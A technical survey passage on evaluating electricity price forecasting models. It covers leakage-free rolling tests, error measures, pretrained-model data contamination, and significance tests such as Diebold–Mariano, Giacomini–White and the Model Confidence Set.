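A comparison of electricity demand models suggests that in-sample evidence may be good enough to discard weak models, even if it can't rank the strong ones. *Model selection confidence sets for time series models* (2026) describes a method meant to keep every model statistically equivalent to the true process. Over 637 forecasts of hourly demand, nearly all the models it kept had low errors. The excluded models varied widely, and many were much worse. Demand is much smoother than price, though, so the method may work less well for prices.

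### Price errors and the value of a power plant

The ranking can also depend on what the forecast is for. Heydari and Siddiqui fitted four models to 1,095 days of British electricity and gas prices, up to March 2004, and tested them on the 1,010 days to the end of 2006. The simplest model, in which both log prices return to a fixed mean at a constant speed, had the lowest in-sample error and the best long-term forecasts of the four linear models they considered. The rival models add a spike regime for electricity or let volatility change at random.

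They then used each model to value a 100-megawatt gas-fired power plant. A flexible plant runs only on days when electricity is worth more than the gas needed to generate it, while an inflexible one runs every day. The price errors in the table are root mean square errors on log prices.

| Model | Price error | Flexible plant (£ million) | Inflexible plant (£ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant volatility | 0.426 | 6.5 | 3.8 |
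| Spike regime for electricity | 0.430 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| Changing volatility for electricity | 0.457 | 8.2 | 4.9 |
| Changing volatility for both | 0.491 | 9.7 | 5.6 |
| *Value at actual prices* | | *10.4* | *7.0* |

The model with the lowest price error undervalued a flexible plant by 38%, while the one with the highest price error undervalued it by only 7%. The owner gains from high prices and can stop production when prices are low, so the plant's value over three years depends on how often prices spike and how high they go, and hardly at all on the dates of the spikes. A model that produces the right number of spikes on the wrong days can therefore value the plant well even though its daily price errors are large.

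The contrast is partly due to Heydari and Siddiqui measuring price errors on simulated price paths instead of average forecasts, which penalises any model that simulates large swings. Even a model with exactly the right distribution would have an error about 41% higher on its simulated paths than on a forecast at the mean, because the random movements in the simulation add to those in the actual price.

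The valuation test is biased in the other direction, towards whichever model simulates the largest price swings, because prices were calmer in the estimation period than in the test and all four models undervalued the plant. Heydari and Siddiqui repeated the valuation forty times, adding a week of data each time and looking two years ahead. The models with changing volatility again did better than the linear one, but this time the one where only electricity had changing volatility did best overall.

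### Seasons, spikes and short tests

Nan and colleagues' results for Britain varied greatly from season to season. The team compared models for five half-hours using four error measures (squared and absolute errors, each in pounds and in percent), which gives 20 comparisons per season. The table shows how often each kind of model had the lowest error.

| Test period in 2006 | ARMAX | Fixed regression | Nonlinear models |
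|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | 7 | 0 | 13 |
| April–June | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| July–September | 4 | 5 | 11 |

Nan and colleagues suggest that nonlinear models suit winter, when cold weather and gas shortages can suddenly make power scarce, and that ARMAX is good enough for the rest of the year. The spring results support this, but the time-varying model made its largest gains in summer, when it cut the squared error by 44% in the early afternoon and by 46% at the evening peak. Prices spiked in summer as well as winter, so spikes may explain the pattern better than the season does.

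The ranking also changed when Nan and colleagues dampened the spikes in the estimation data. ARMAX then came first in 34 of the 60 seasonal comparisons, up from 26, and in all four comparisons for the winter evening peak, up from none. Some of the nonlinear models' advantage may therefore come from limiting how much spikes affect the estimates, as in the German long-horizon forecasts.

Even the two large summer gains weren't statistically significant, with p-values of 0.16 and 0.24. Each seasonal test has only 61 to 64 days, so a few price spikes can determine the result. Suppose one model misses a spike by £200 and another by £150. That day alone changes the difference between their mean squared errors by 273 in a 64-day test, 93 in a 189-day test and 24 in a 730-day test. The lack of a significant winner in Britain is therefore weak evidence that the models are equally good. More recent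 work often uses longer tests. *Electricity Price Forecasting* (2026) compares linear models, neural networks and online learning over a 730-day test period.

Model rankings can change even during a long test if the market keeps changing. *Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market* (2024) compared models of Irish prices over 11 test quarters. Mean absolute errors rose almost fivefold even for the best models, and more complex models weren't more accurate. In the second quarter of 2022, a tree-based model and a neural network overtook the model that usually led, but both lost accuracy again in the next quarter.

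## How should an out-of-sample test be set up?

In an out-of-sample test, each day's forecast should use only information that a real forecaster would have had before that day's auction closed. Information from later days can still enter through the choice of settings, the data files or a pretrained model.

### One day of a rolling test

Suppose the delivery day is Thursday 14 March 2024, and the forecaster uses an ARX regression for each hour with a 730-day calibration window. Wednesday's work goes as follows:

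1. Collect the inputs. The newest prices available are Wednesday's. Grid operators supply demand, wind and solar forecasts for Thursday. The latest closing prices for gas, coal and carbon are Tuesday's, because Wednesday's trading hasn't finished. Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, use fuel prices with this two-day lag, and so does *Electricity Price Forecasting*.
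2. Estimate the model on 15 March 2022 to 13 March 2024. If it uses transformed prices, the median and spread for the transformation must come from these 730 days alone. Values calculated once from the whole dataset would give a model in 2021 a hint of how high prices went in 2022.
3. Forecast all of Thursday's prices before noon, convert them back to euros and save them.
4. Score the forecasts once the auction results are out. Then drop 15 March 2022 from the window, add 14 March 2024, and repeat the process for Friday.

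Filling gaps in the data can also leak information. *Electricity Price Forecasting* filled gaps in the Spanish demand and renewable forecasts with regressions on the actual values, which nobody has before the auction. The effect is probably small if there were few gaps. Lipiecki and Weron avoided the problem for demand by copying the forecast for the previous hour or day.

### Training, validation and test data

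Most models have settings that estimation doesn't determine, such as the number of units in a neural network. The forecaster therefore splits the data into three consecutive parts, then estimates the model with each candidate setting on the first part (the training data), chooses among the settings using the second (the validation data), and judges the final model on the third (the test data).

Lago and colleagues trained their Nordic neural network on data from 1 January 2013 to 7 March 2016, validated it on the next 42 weeks, and tested it from 27 December 2016 to 24 December 2018. During the test they kept the settings fixed but re-estimated the weights every day on the latest four years of data. The validation weeks thus became training data, which is fine because they came before the days being forecast.

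Choosing settings on the test data makes the model look better than it is. Suppose fifty settings all have a true mean absolute error of €10, and their measured errors vary independently by chance, with a standard deviation of €0.20. The lowest measured error will be about €9.55 on average, an apparent gain of 4.5%. In practice, errors from similar settings are correlated, which makes the bias smaller, but it can still matter because good price models often differ by only a few percent.

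The validation error of the chosen model is too low for the same reason. *Electricity Price Forecasting* tried 500 combinations of settings for each of seven model types, and then used the same two validation years to decide which forecasts to average. It acknowledges that this may overfit the validation data. Its test errors don't have this bias, because the test years weren't used to make the choice.

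The test data should also be the last part of the dataset. Lago and colleagues found studies that drew their test weeks at random from the whole dataset, so the models had trained on days just before and just after each test week. Predicting those weeks is much easier than forecasting the future. Leave-one-out cross-validation has the same problem.

### The guidelines of Lago and colleagues

Many of the studies that Lago and colleagues reviewed used four test weeks, one from each season, and another tested a neural network on a single day. With so few weeks, researchers can pick periods that suit their model, even unintentionally. Four weeks are also likely to miss rare events, such as maintenance at several power plants at once. Lago and colleagues therefore recommend at least a year of test data. They used two years of 364 days each, so that every weekday counts equally.

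The guidelines also call for daily recalibration, because a company would normally re-estimate its model as new prices arrive. Recalibrating the new model but not the benchmark will exaggerate the improvement.

Benchmarks should be strong and properly tuned. One study in the review reused a neural network's settings from research that covered another market and used different inputs, without retuning them. Lago and colleagues released LEAR and their neural network as free software, with the data and forecasts for five markets, so that others could compare new models on the same days.

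They also ask researchers to choose all settings before the test, use several markets, test whether differences are statistically significant, and report computing time. As a rule of thumb, they think a model is unlikely to be suitable for daily use if it takes more than 30 to 60 minutes to recalibrate.

### Error measures

For $N$ prices $p_i$ and forecasts $\hat p_i$, the mean absolute error (MAE) and root mean square error (RMSE) are

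$$\text{MAE}=\frac1N\sum_i|p_i-\hat p_i|,\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_i(p_i-\hat p_i)^2}.$$

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and its symmetric version (sMAPE) are

$$\text{MAPE}=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_i\frac{|p_i-\hat p_i|}{|p_i|},\qquad \text{sMAPE}=\frac{100\%}{N}\sum_i\frac{2|p_i-\hat p_i|}{|p_i|+|\hat p_i|}.$$

MAPE fails when prices are close to zero. An error of €5 counts as 5% at a price of €100 but as 5,000% at a price of €0.10. In the German data of Lago and colleagues, the individual models had MAPEs of 83% to 133% but sMAPEs of about 15% to 17%. MAPE can also rank models badly. In Belgium, a LEAR model had the lowest MAPE of the individual models but a higher MAE than all four neural networks.

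sMAPE can't exceed 200%, but it has a different problem with negative prices. Whenever the price and the forecast have opposite signs, sMAPE is exactly 200%, however large the error. A forecast of €1 for a price of −€1 scores the same as a forecast of €100 for a price of −€100. Published values may also follow different formulas. Hornek and colleagues, for example, leave out the factor of 2, which halves the result.

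Lago and colleagues recommend rMAE, the model's MAE divided by that of a naive forecast on the same test data, because it makes results easier to compare across markets and years. The best German MAE was €3.44 in their test of 2016 and 2017 and €12.59 in Lipiecki and Weron's test of 2021 to 2025, but the difference is due more to the market than to the models. rMAE values are comparable only if they use the same naive forecast. Lago and colleagues repeat the price from a week earlier. *Electricity Price Forecasting* does this only for Saturdays, Sundays and Mondays and repeats the previous day's price on other days, so its rMAE values aren't comparable with theirs.

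### Forecasting the median or the mean

The best single forecast depends on the error measure. Suppose tomorrow's price has a 90% chance of being €50 and a 10% chance of being €300. The median, €50, minimizes the expected absolute error, while the mean, €75, minimizes the expected squared error.

| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| €50 (median) | 25 | 6,250 |
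| €75 (mean) | 45 | 5,625 |

The median minimises the expected absolute error, and the mean minimises the expected squared error. A forecaster should therefore decide which one to forecast and score the model with the matching error measure. Lipiecki and Weron use the median of each model's predicted distribution as its point forecast, so their RMSE figures may understate how well the models could forecast the mean.

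Lago and colleagues prefer absolute errors because the cost of buying electricity is proportional to its price. This is a reasonable default, but the loss from a bad forecast depends on the decision it changes. A €20 error costs a battery operator nothing if the battery would have charged and discharged in the same hours anyway.

### Scoring a range of likely prices

Some forecasts give quantiles. A 90% quantile of €120, for example, means a 90% chance that the price will be €120 or less. The pinball loss for a forecast $\hat q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ is

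$$\text{PL}_\tau=\begin{cases}\tau\,(p-\hat q), & p\ge\hat q\\ (1-\tau)(\hat q-p), & p<\hat q.\end{cases}$$

If the forecast for the 90% quantile is €120, the pinball loss is 27 when the price is €150 and only 3 when it is €90. A forecaster therefore minimises the expected loss by choosing a value that the price exceeds only 10% of the time. At the median, the pinball loss is half the absolute error.

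If $F(y)$ is the predicted probability that the price is at most $y$, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) is

$$\text{CRPS}=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\left(F(y)-\mathbf 1\{p\le y\}\right)^2dy\approx 2\times\text{average pinball loss},$$

where $\mathbf 1\{p\le y\}$ is 1 if the actual price is at most $y$ and 0 otherwise, and the average covers many evenly spaced quantiles. CRPS is in euros per megawatt-hour, and for a forecast that gives a single price with certainty it equals the absolute error. Lipiecki and Weron point out that some electricity price studies leave out the factor of 2 and still call the result CRPS, which makes their forecasts look twice as accurate.

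A better CRPS doesn't guarantee a more profitable forecast. Lipiecki and Weron simulated a small German battery that buys power in one hour and sells it later the same day. TabPFN-3, a pretrained model, had a 14% lower CRPS than a neural network. Without price limits on the bids, trading on TabPFN-3's forecasts earned only 1% more over five years (€131,900 against €130,400). With the most cautious limits, trading on the neural network's forecasts earned 7% more.

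### LEAR and neural networks since 2021

The results of Lago and colleagues show the state of the field in 2021. The table compares the average of four LEAR forecasts, each made with a different calibration window, with the average of the forecasts from four neural networks with different settings.

| Market | LEAR, rMAE | Neural networks, rMAE | LEAR, RMSE | Neural networks, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
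| Nordic | 0.420 | 0.403 | 3.36 | 3.33 |
| Chicago area | 0.476 | 0.439 | 5.13 | 4.64 |
| Belgium | 0.604 | 0.573 | 15.97 | 16.13 |
| France | 0.543 | 0.533 | 10.68 | 11.74 |
| Germany | 0.395 | 0.377 | 6.51 | 6.00 |

The neural networks had lower absolute errors than LEAR in every market, by 2% to 8%, and the differences were statistically significant. LEAR had the lower RMSE in Belgium and France. It may have helped the neural networks on absolute error that they were trained to minimise it, while LEAR minimises squared error. Each daily recalibration took 20 to 25 seconds for LEAR and 8 to 20 minutes for the neural networks.

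Newer models have beaten both. Lipiecki and Weron tested nine pretrained models on prices from 2021 through 2025. The neural network in their table is a newer version that predicts a whole distribution.

| Model | Germany: MAE | CRPS | Poland: MAE | CRPS | Spain: MAE | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAR | 15.93 | 12.23 | 14.86 | 11.44 | 13.33 | 10.06 |
| Neural network | 14.58 | 10.70 | 14.97 | 10.96 | 12.66 | 9.30 |
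| Chronos-2 (pretrained) | 16.13 | 11.80 | 14.76 | 10.74 | 12.94 | 9.46 |
| TabPFN-3 (pretrained) | 12.59 | 9.15 | 13.25 | 9.61 | 11.18 | 8.15 |

TabPFN-3 takes a table of past inputs and prices and predicts the next day's prices without changing its weights. Unlike most of the other pretrained models, it was significantly more accurate than LEAR and the neural network in all three markets.

*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* (Pan and Ezzat, 2026) tested models on a new dataset of 2025 prices and also found that newer models did better. Chronos-2 had an MAE of 4.11, compared with 4.94 for a neural network and 5.02 for LEAR. Without inputs such as forecast demand, its MAE rose to 4.70. The best result, 3.92, came from averaging the forecasts of Chronos-2 and CING-LEAR, a specialised electricity price model.

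*Electricity Price Forecasting* combines a linear regression with a small neural network. Over two years to January 2025, its best averaged forecasts had an MAE 17% lower in Germany and 14% lower in Spain than those of a single older neural network. Part of this gain comes from averaging, since the best single new model improved on the older network by 12% in Germany and 8% in Spain.

On the open Chicago-area data, the new averaged forecast had an MAE of 2.90, and the older neural network, rerun for the comparison, had 3.08. But Lago and colleagues had published an MAE of 2.78 for their four averaged neural networks on the same two test years. *Electricity Price Forecasting* attributes the benchmark's higher error in the rerun partly to searching for settings with 500 trials instead of 1,500. The new model therefore beat a weaker version of the benchmark but not the best published one.

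LEAR and the 2021 neural networks are still useful benchmarks, but a study that claims to have the most accurate model should now also compare it against TabPFN-3 or an equally strong model.

### A test period that includes 2022

When a test includes the energy crisis, those months can decide the overall ranking. *Electricity Price Forecasting* reports German MAEs separately for three periods:

| Test period | Share of days | LEAR | Older neural network | New averaged forecast |
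|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–August 2021 | 21% | 7.88 | 6.56 | 5.94 |
| September 2021–January 2023 | 46% | 32.54 | 29.76 | 24.31 |
| January 2023–January 2024 | 33% | 17.01 | 17.73 | 11.51 |

Over all three years, the older neural network's MAE was 6% lower than LEAR's, but LEAR did 4% better in the final year. The crisis period contains less than half the days but accounts for 65% of the neural network's total absolute error and 79% of its squared error.

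It is better to keep the 2022 price crisis in the test and report each year separately. Leaving it out would hide how the models cope with a sudden rise in prices, which still matters because German prices doubled again between autumn 2025 and autumn 2026. Averaging the yearly rMAE values then gives a summary that weights each year equally.

### Quarter-hourly prices and revised inputs

A test that runs past 30 September 2025 covers both hourly and quarter-hourly European prices. Lipiecki and Weron, like Grivas and colleagues, average the quarter-hourly data into hourly values. Forecasters who need every quarter-hour can predict all 96 prices, as *PriceFM* (2025) does, but they shouldn't pool those errors with earlier hourly ones. Suppose each quarter-hour's error is the sum of a part shared across the hour, with a standard deviation of €10, and a part independent of the other quarter-hours,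 with a standard deviation of €6. The RMSE is then €11.70 for quarter-hours but €10.40 for hourly averages of the same forecasts. The change from hourly to quarter-hourly prices would therefore raise the RMSE by 12% even if the model were just as good.

Archived inputs may differ from what forecasters had at the time. Under EU Regulation 543/2013, grid operators have until 18:00 to publish their wind and solar forecasts for the next day, six hours after bidding closes. The archive may therefore contain a forecast that came out too late to use, or a later revision. *Hopformer* (2026), which uses price data from the same five markets as Lago and colleagues, notes that static files can't show whether forecasts were revised after they were issued. It is safest to save the inputs every morning. For older data, the forecaster can at least repeat the test with the previous day's wind and solar forecasts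 to see how much the model ranking changes.

### Pretrained models that may have seen the test prices

A model trained on the test prices may have memorized them. Even if its developers left those prices out, it may have learned about the same events from related series. For example, a model tested on Belgian prices from 2022 may have been trained on French prices from that year, which also reflect the crisis.

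In *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025) traced 401 datasets used to train or test 22 pretrained models. All but 6% of the datasets had been used to train at least one of the models. The same data often appear under different names, which makes overlaps hard to find. The five price series of Lago and colleagues are now part of *fev-bench* (2025), a public benchmark for forecasting models, so developers may have used them to choose between designs.

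Pretraining contamination may have only a modest effect on accuracy. Yang, Sehgal and Bayati (2026), in *How much does pretraining contamination help time series foundation models?*, compared rain gauges included in the training data of an earlier Chronos model with nearby gauges that weren't. Any advantage on the included gauges was below about 6% of the model's prediction loss. This result may not apply to electricity prices, and a 6% difference would be enough to change many of the rankings above.

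Lipiecki and Weron's results allow a more direct check. They tested two versions of Chronos-2 of the same size, one trained partly on real data and the other only on synthetic data. The synthetic version was slightly more accurate in Germany and Poland and slightly less accurate in Spain, so Chronos-2 seems to have gained little from any test prices in its training data. TabPFN-3 was trained only on synthetic data, so its lead can't come from having seen test prices in training.

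Comparing a model's results on old and new data is less conclusive. In Pan and Ezzat's study, TOTO was the best pretrained model on 2014 competition data but did much worse than Chronos-2 on the 2025 prices. TOTO may have been trained on the older data, but the two datasets also differ in other ways. Yang and colleagues, for example, found that rainfall recorded after a model's release was easier to predict for reasons unrelated to training.

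The cleanest test of a model trained on real data uses only prices from after the end of its training data. This can leave a very short test period. For example, *PriceFM*'s training data run to 2024, so Lipiecki and Weron couldn't include the model in their five-year comparison.

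## When is a difference in forecast accuracy more than chance?

A model may have a lower average error over a test period by chance, especially if a few price spikes decided the result. The Diebold–Mariano test, the usual check in electricity price forecasting, compares the average difference between two models' errors with the differences that chance would produce. Its p-value depends on how the forecaster defines the errors, allows for correlation between days and counts the comparisons.

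### The Diebold–Mariano statistic

Let the loss differential $\Delta_d$ be model A's mean absolute error over the hours of day $d$ minus model B's. A positive value means that B did better that day. The average over $N$ days, $\bar\Delta$, has variance

$$\operatorname{Var}(\bar\Delta)=\frac1N\left[\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{N-1}\left(1-\frac kN\right)\gamma_k\right]\approx\frac{\omega^2}{N},\qquad \omega^2=\gamma_0+2\sum_{k\ge1}\gamma_k .$$

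Here $\gamma_0$ is the variance of the daily differential, and $\gamma_k$ is its covariance with the differential $k$ days earlier. Together they give the long-run variance $\omega^2$, which exceeds $\gamma_0$ if days when one model forecasts better tend to come in runs.

If the mean and the covariances are stable and the correlation fades with distance, $\bar\Delta$ is approximately normal in a long test. Dividing it by its standard error gives

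$$\text{DM}=\frac{\sqrt N\,\bar\Delta}{\hat\omega}.$$

If the two models are equally accurate on average, this statistic falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time.

Suppose that the average differential is €0.50 per megawatt-hour and its standard deviation is €6. The table gives the statistic and its two-sided p-value.

| Test length | Uncorrelated days | Long-run variance 50% higher |
|---|---|---|
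| 365 days | 1.59 (p = 0.11) | 1.30 (p = 0.19) |
| 730 days | 2.25 (p = 0.024) | 1.84 (p = 0.066) |

A correlation of just 0.2 between one day's differential and the next, shrinking by the same factor with each further day (0.04 after two days), raises the long-run variance by half. A forecaster who ignored this correlation would find a significant difference between equally good models 11% of the time instead of 5%.

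A result that isn't significant may only mean that the test was too short. If model B really is €0.50 better and the days are correlated in this way, a two-year test has about a 45% chance of finding a difference that is significant at the 5% level. Raising that chance to 80% would take more than four and a half years of test data.

Lago and colleagues recommend running two one-sided tests, one in each direction, because these tests show which model is better. A one-sided p-value is half the two-sided one if the difference is in the tested direction, so 0.066 becomes 0.033. But a forecaster who runs both tests at the 5% level has a 10% chance of concluding that one model is better when the two are equally good.

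### Correcting for correlation between days

The usual estimate of the long-run variance is the one by Newey and West:

$$\hat\omega^2=\hat\gamma_0+2\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(1-\frac{k}{K+1}\right)\hat\gamma_k .$$

The forecaster chooses the number of lags $K$. The declining weights keep the estimate from becoming negative, but they leave out some of the correlation. With seven lags, the covariance between the same weekday in consecutive weeks gets a weight of one eighth. More lags capture more of the correlation but make the estimate noisier. The R package ForeComp computes how the choice of $K$ changes the rate of false rejections and the chance of detecting a real difference.

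Software packages handle this differently:

- epftoolbox's *Diebold-Mariano test*, part of the free software by Lago and colleagues, seems to make no correction. The formula in their study uses the plain standard deviation, and the function has no setting for lags.
- Aptech, which makes the GAUSS statistics package, sets the number of lags to the forecast horizon minus one. For forecasts one day ahead, this is zero.
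- statsmodels uses at least the cube root of the number of observations, rounded up, which is 10 lags for 730 days. It also scores squared errors by default, whereas epftoolbox scores absolute errors.

The rule of using horizon minus one lags comes from the theory that errors of ideal one-step forecasts are uncorrelated. Real models aren't ideal, and even when their errors are uncorrelated, the sizes of those errors are usually correlated because volatile days cluster. In the 730-day example, a forecaster would typically get a p-value of about 0.02 with no lags and about 0.06 with seven or ten lags.

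Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold's small-sample correction multiplies the statistic by

$$\sqrt{\frac{N+1-2h+h(h-1)/N}{N}},$$

where $h$ is the horizon in days, and takes the p-value from a t-distribution. For one-day forecasts over a year, the factor is 0.999, so it hardly matters. In a four-week test it turns a statistic of 2.00 into 1.96 and raises the p-value from 0.046 to 0.060. It does not correct for correlation between days when $h$ is 1, so it can't replace the Newey–West estimate.

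### 24 hourly tests or one daily test

A forecaster should not treat two years of hourly differentials as 17,520 independent observations. If the differentials for any two hours of the same day have a correlation of 0.6, doing so would make the test statistic about 3.8 times too large. Lago and colleagues recommend either a separate test for each hour or a joint test on one number per day.

For absolute errors, the joint test uses each model's total absolute error for the day. For squared errors, their version takes the square root of each model's daily sum of squares before subtracting, which makes extreme days count for less. If the two models' roots are 2,000 and 1,000 on a crisis day and 50 and 60 on a normal day, 100 normal days offset the crisis day. Without the square roots, it would take about 2,700 normal days.

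The epftoolbox documentation includes joint and hourly tests of the averaged neural network and LEAR forecasts for the Nordic market. The joint test favours the neural networks, with a one-sided p-value of 0.003. In the hourly tests, the neural networks are significantly better at the 5% level in 14 of the 24 hours, but LEAR is significantly better in the first two hours after midnight, which is easy to miss in the joint result. In the German data of *Electricity Price Forecasting*, LEAR also had the lowest root mean square error in the first hour and did worse later in the day.

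Testing each hour separately gives more detail but also more false positives. With 24 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false rejection is $1-0.95^{24}$, or 71%. Correlation between the hours lowers this chance to about 38% if every pair of hours has a correlation of 0.6, and 16% if the correlation is 0.9.

The expected number of false rejections is 1.2 in every case. When the hours are correlated, a false rejection is less likely to occur at all, but several tend to occur together, so a run of significant afternoon hours is weaker evidence than it looks.

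The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. In the Nordic example, the threshold becomes 0.0021, and the neural networks are still significantly better in 7 of the 14 hours. The correction is stricter than necessary when the hours are correlated.

### Errors that cancel

The definition of the daily loss can change what the test compares. *Electricity Price Forecasting* first adds up the signed errors of the 24 hours and only then takes the absolute value or the square:

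$$\Delta_d=\left|\sum_{h}\left(\hat p^A_{d,h}-p_{d,h}\right)\right|-\left|\sum_{h}\left(\hat p^B_{d,h}-p_{d,h}\right)\right| .$$

Positive and negative errors within a day therefore cancel. Suppose model A is €20 too high in twelve hours and €20 too low in the other twelve, while model B is €2 too high in every hour. A's daily error is zero and B's is €48, so A scores better under this definition, although its mean absolute error is ten times B's. The text also describes the tests as based on "daily aggregated forecast errors rather than hourly errors", which matches the formula.

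This amounts to testing forecasts of the daily average price. That is the right test for a factory that buys the same amount of power every hour, but of little use to a battery operator, who needs to know which hours are cheap. The two kinds of test can also rank models differently. In the study by Grivas and colleagues, boosting and the elastic net had the same average score for hourly prices, but boosting did better on the daily average.

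*Electricity Price Forecasting* compares small linear regressions, neural networks and hybrids that add the two together. To save time, it starts each day's training from the previous day's weights instead of from scratch. Each day's training uses a separately tuned window of recent data. The study also combines ten versions of each model, with weights that depend on their past errors. The table shows mean absolute errors over the 730 test days.

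| Model | Germany: single | Combined | Spain: single | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small linear regression | 13.86 | 12.65 | 11.97 | 11.32 |
| Neural network | 13.07 | 11.66 | 11.57 | 10.92 |
| Hybrid | 12.39 | 11.66 | 11.69 | 10.79 |
| Hybrid, starting from least-squares estimates | 12.36 | 11.55 | 12.32 | 10.82 |
| Older neural network | 13.95 | | 12.54 | |
| Additive model with online learning | 15.34 | | 13.13 | |
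| LEAR | 16.16 | | 13.24 | |

The tests use seven Newey–West lags and the small-sample correction. In Germany, the combined hybrid that starts from least-squares estimates was significantly better than every other model except the combined neural network and the other combined hybrid in the table. Most of the new models significantly beat the older benchmarks. The results were similar with squared errors.

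The lead over LEAR and the older neural network is so large that it would probably also be significant with hourly absolute errors. The order of the close competitors is less certain. The study's 18 models allow 306 one-sided comparisons in each market. If all the models were equally good, about 15 of these would be significant at the 5% level. *Electricity Price Forecasting* acknowledges the problem but doesn't correct for it, because such corrections aren't common practice in the field.

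It does check that the loss differentials are stationary, using a test that rules out a random walk. A differential whose average shifts once, for example at the end of a crisis, can still pass that test.

The choice of loss also matters for forecasts of the whole price distribution. *Analyzing Uncertainty Quantification in Statistical and Deep Learning Models* (Lebedev, Das and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of LEAR and neural networks on German prices and found that the ranking depended on the error measure. A significant result on one measure therefore doesn't show which model is better in general.

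### Predicting which model will do better tomorrow

The Diebold–Mariano test concerns the average over the whole test period. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, proposed testing whether a forecaster could have predicted which model would do better, given what was known at the time. Lago and colleagues describe the test as a regression,

$$\Delta_d=\phi_0+\phi_1\Delta_{d-1}+\epsilon_d ,$$

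in which both coefficients are zero under the null hypothesis. With only the constant, it reduces to the Diebold–Mariano test. The statistic is

$$\text{GW}=N\,\bar z^{\top}\hat\Omega^{-1}\bar z,\qquad z_d=\begin{pmatrix}\Delta_d\\ \Delta_{d-1}\Delta_d\end{pmatrix},$$

where $\hat\Omega$ is the average of $z_dz_d^{\top}$. Under the null hypothesis, it follows a chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom in large samples, so the 5% threshold is 5.99.

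Positive correlation between days lowers the Diebold–Mariano statistic but can raise the Giacomini–White statistic. In the 730-day example with a correlation of 0.2, the Diebold–Mariano statistic is 1.84, which isn't significant. The Giacomini–White statistic would be about 31 if the differentials are roughly normal, because yesterday's differential helps to predict today's. Model B is better on average, but the expected differential is $0.4+0.2\Delta_{d-1}$, so A is the better choice after a day on which its error was more than €2 lower than B's. Switching by this rule would lower the average error by €0.27 compared with always using B.

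A significant Giacomini–White result can thus mean that one model is better on average, that which model is better changes predictably over time, or both. Lago and colleagues used this test to compare LEAR and the neural networks, so predictable changes may explain part of their significant results. In the Nordic example, at least, the average difference seems to matter too.

### Nested models

A model is nested in a larger one if it is a special case of it. For example, an ARX regression without a gas price is nested in the same regression with one. This causes a problem for tests based on the models' true parameters. If the gas price has no predictive value, its true coefficient is zero, so the two models make identical forecasts at their true parameters. The loss differential is then exactly zero every day, and the test has nothing to measure.

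In practice the forecaster has to estimate the coefficients, so the forecasts differ. Twenty useless coefficients estimated from 730 days raise the expected squared error by about 2.7%. If the calibration window grows, this increase shrinks towards zero, and so does the variance of the differential. The usual normal distribution for the test statistic can then be wrong even in a very long test. With a rolling window of fixed length, neither shrinks to zero, so the normal approximation still works.

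Giacomini and White test the forecasting method, which includes the estimation procedure and the window as well as the model. For one extra input and a rolling window, equal accuracy in squared error then means that the input's true coefficient is about one standard error from zero. At that distance, including the input reduces the expected squared error by as much as estimating its coefficient increases it.

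Giacomini and White applied their test to forecasts of eight US economic series from a set of 146 monthly variables. A stepwise selection procedure performed poorly for most series, often worse than very simple benchmarks. Shrinking the coefficients worked best for measures of real activity, but for price indexes no method clearly outperformed a plain autoregression.

Clark and West's test is an alternative for nested models. It adds the squared difference between the two forecasts to the squared-error differential, to compensate for the larger model's estimation noise. It tests whether the extra inputs have any predictive value, so a significant result doesn't mean that including them lowers the error with the data available.

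### Choosing among many models

If a forecaster compares fifty models with a benchmark and tests only the best one, the usual p-value is far too low. In the 730-day example with uncorrelated days, a statistic of 2.25 has a one-sided p-value of 0.012 for a single comparison. The p-value rises to 0.06 if that statistic is the best of five independent comparisons, and to 0.46 if it is the best of fifty.

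White's Reality Check, from 2000, makes this correction without assuming independence:

1. For each model, calculate the average amount by which it beat the benchmark, and note the largest.
2. Draw blocks of consecutive days at random, with repetition, to make an artificial test period of the same length. Use the same days for every model, which preserves the correlations between them.
3. Recalculate the averages, subtract each model's original average so that no model has a real advantage, and note the largest again.
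4. Repeat this a thousand times or more. The p-value is the share of artificial periods in which the largest average exceeds the original one.

The third step treats even a terrible model as equal to the benchmark. A few bad and erratic models can therefore produce large averages by chance and hide a real improvement by another model. Hansen's 2005 test of superior predictive ability reduces this problem by dividing each average by its standard error and no longer treating clearly inferior models as equal to the benchmark. With 730 days, a model is clearly inferior if it falls more than about 1.9 standard errors below the benchmark. r-universe's *Reality Check and Predictive Ability Tests for Forecast Evaluation* (2026) describes an R package that includes both tests.

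The Model Confidence Set, by Hansen, Lunde and Nason, compares models without a benchmark. It first tests whether all the models are equally accurate. If the test rejects this, the procedure removes the model with the worst standardised loss and tests the rest again. It stops when the remaining models don't differ significantly. At a 90% confidence level, the final set contains the best model at least 90% of the time in large samples.

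A short or noisy test leaves many models in the set, so being in it is not evidence that a model is good. But for a comparison of 18 models, the set is easier to interpret than 306 separate p-values. None of these methods can correct for models that the forecaster tried on the test data and left out of the comparison.

### When the ranking changes

Two models can have the same average error over a test period even if the more accurate one changes partway through. Suppose model A's average error is €2 per megawatt-hour lower than model B's in the first year and €2 higher in the second. The average difference over the two years is zero, so the Diebold–Mariano statistic is also zero.

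Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test, from 2010, uses a moving average over $m$ days:

$$F_t=\frac{\sqrt m}{\hat\omega}\cdot\frac1m\sum_{d=t-m+1}^{t}\Delta_d .$$

The forecaster compares the largest absolute value of $F_t$ with a threshold that allows for the search over many periods. If $m$ is 30% of the test period, the 5% threshold is about 3.0 instead of 1.96. In the two-year example, if the daily standard deviation around each year's average is €6 and the forecaster uses seven Newey–West lags, $F_t$ typically reaches at least 3.6 in each direction. The test therefore detects the change.

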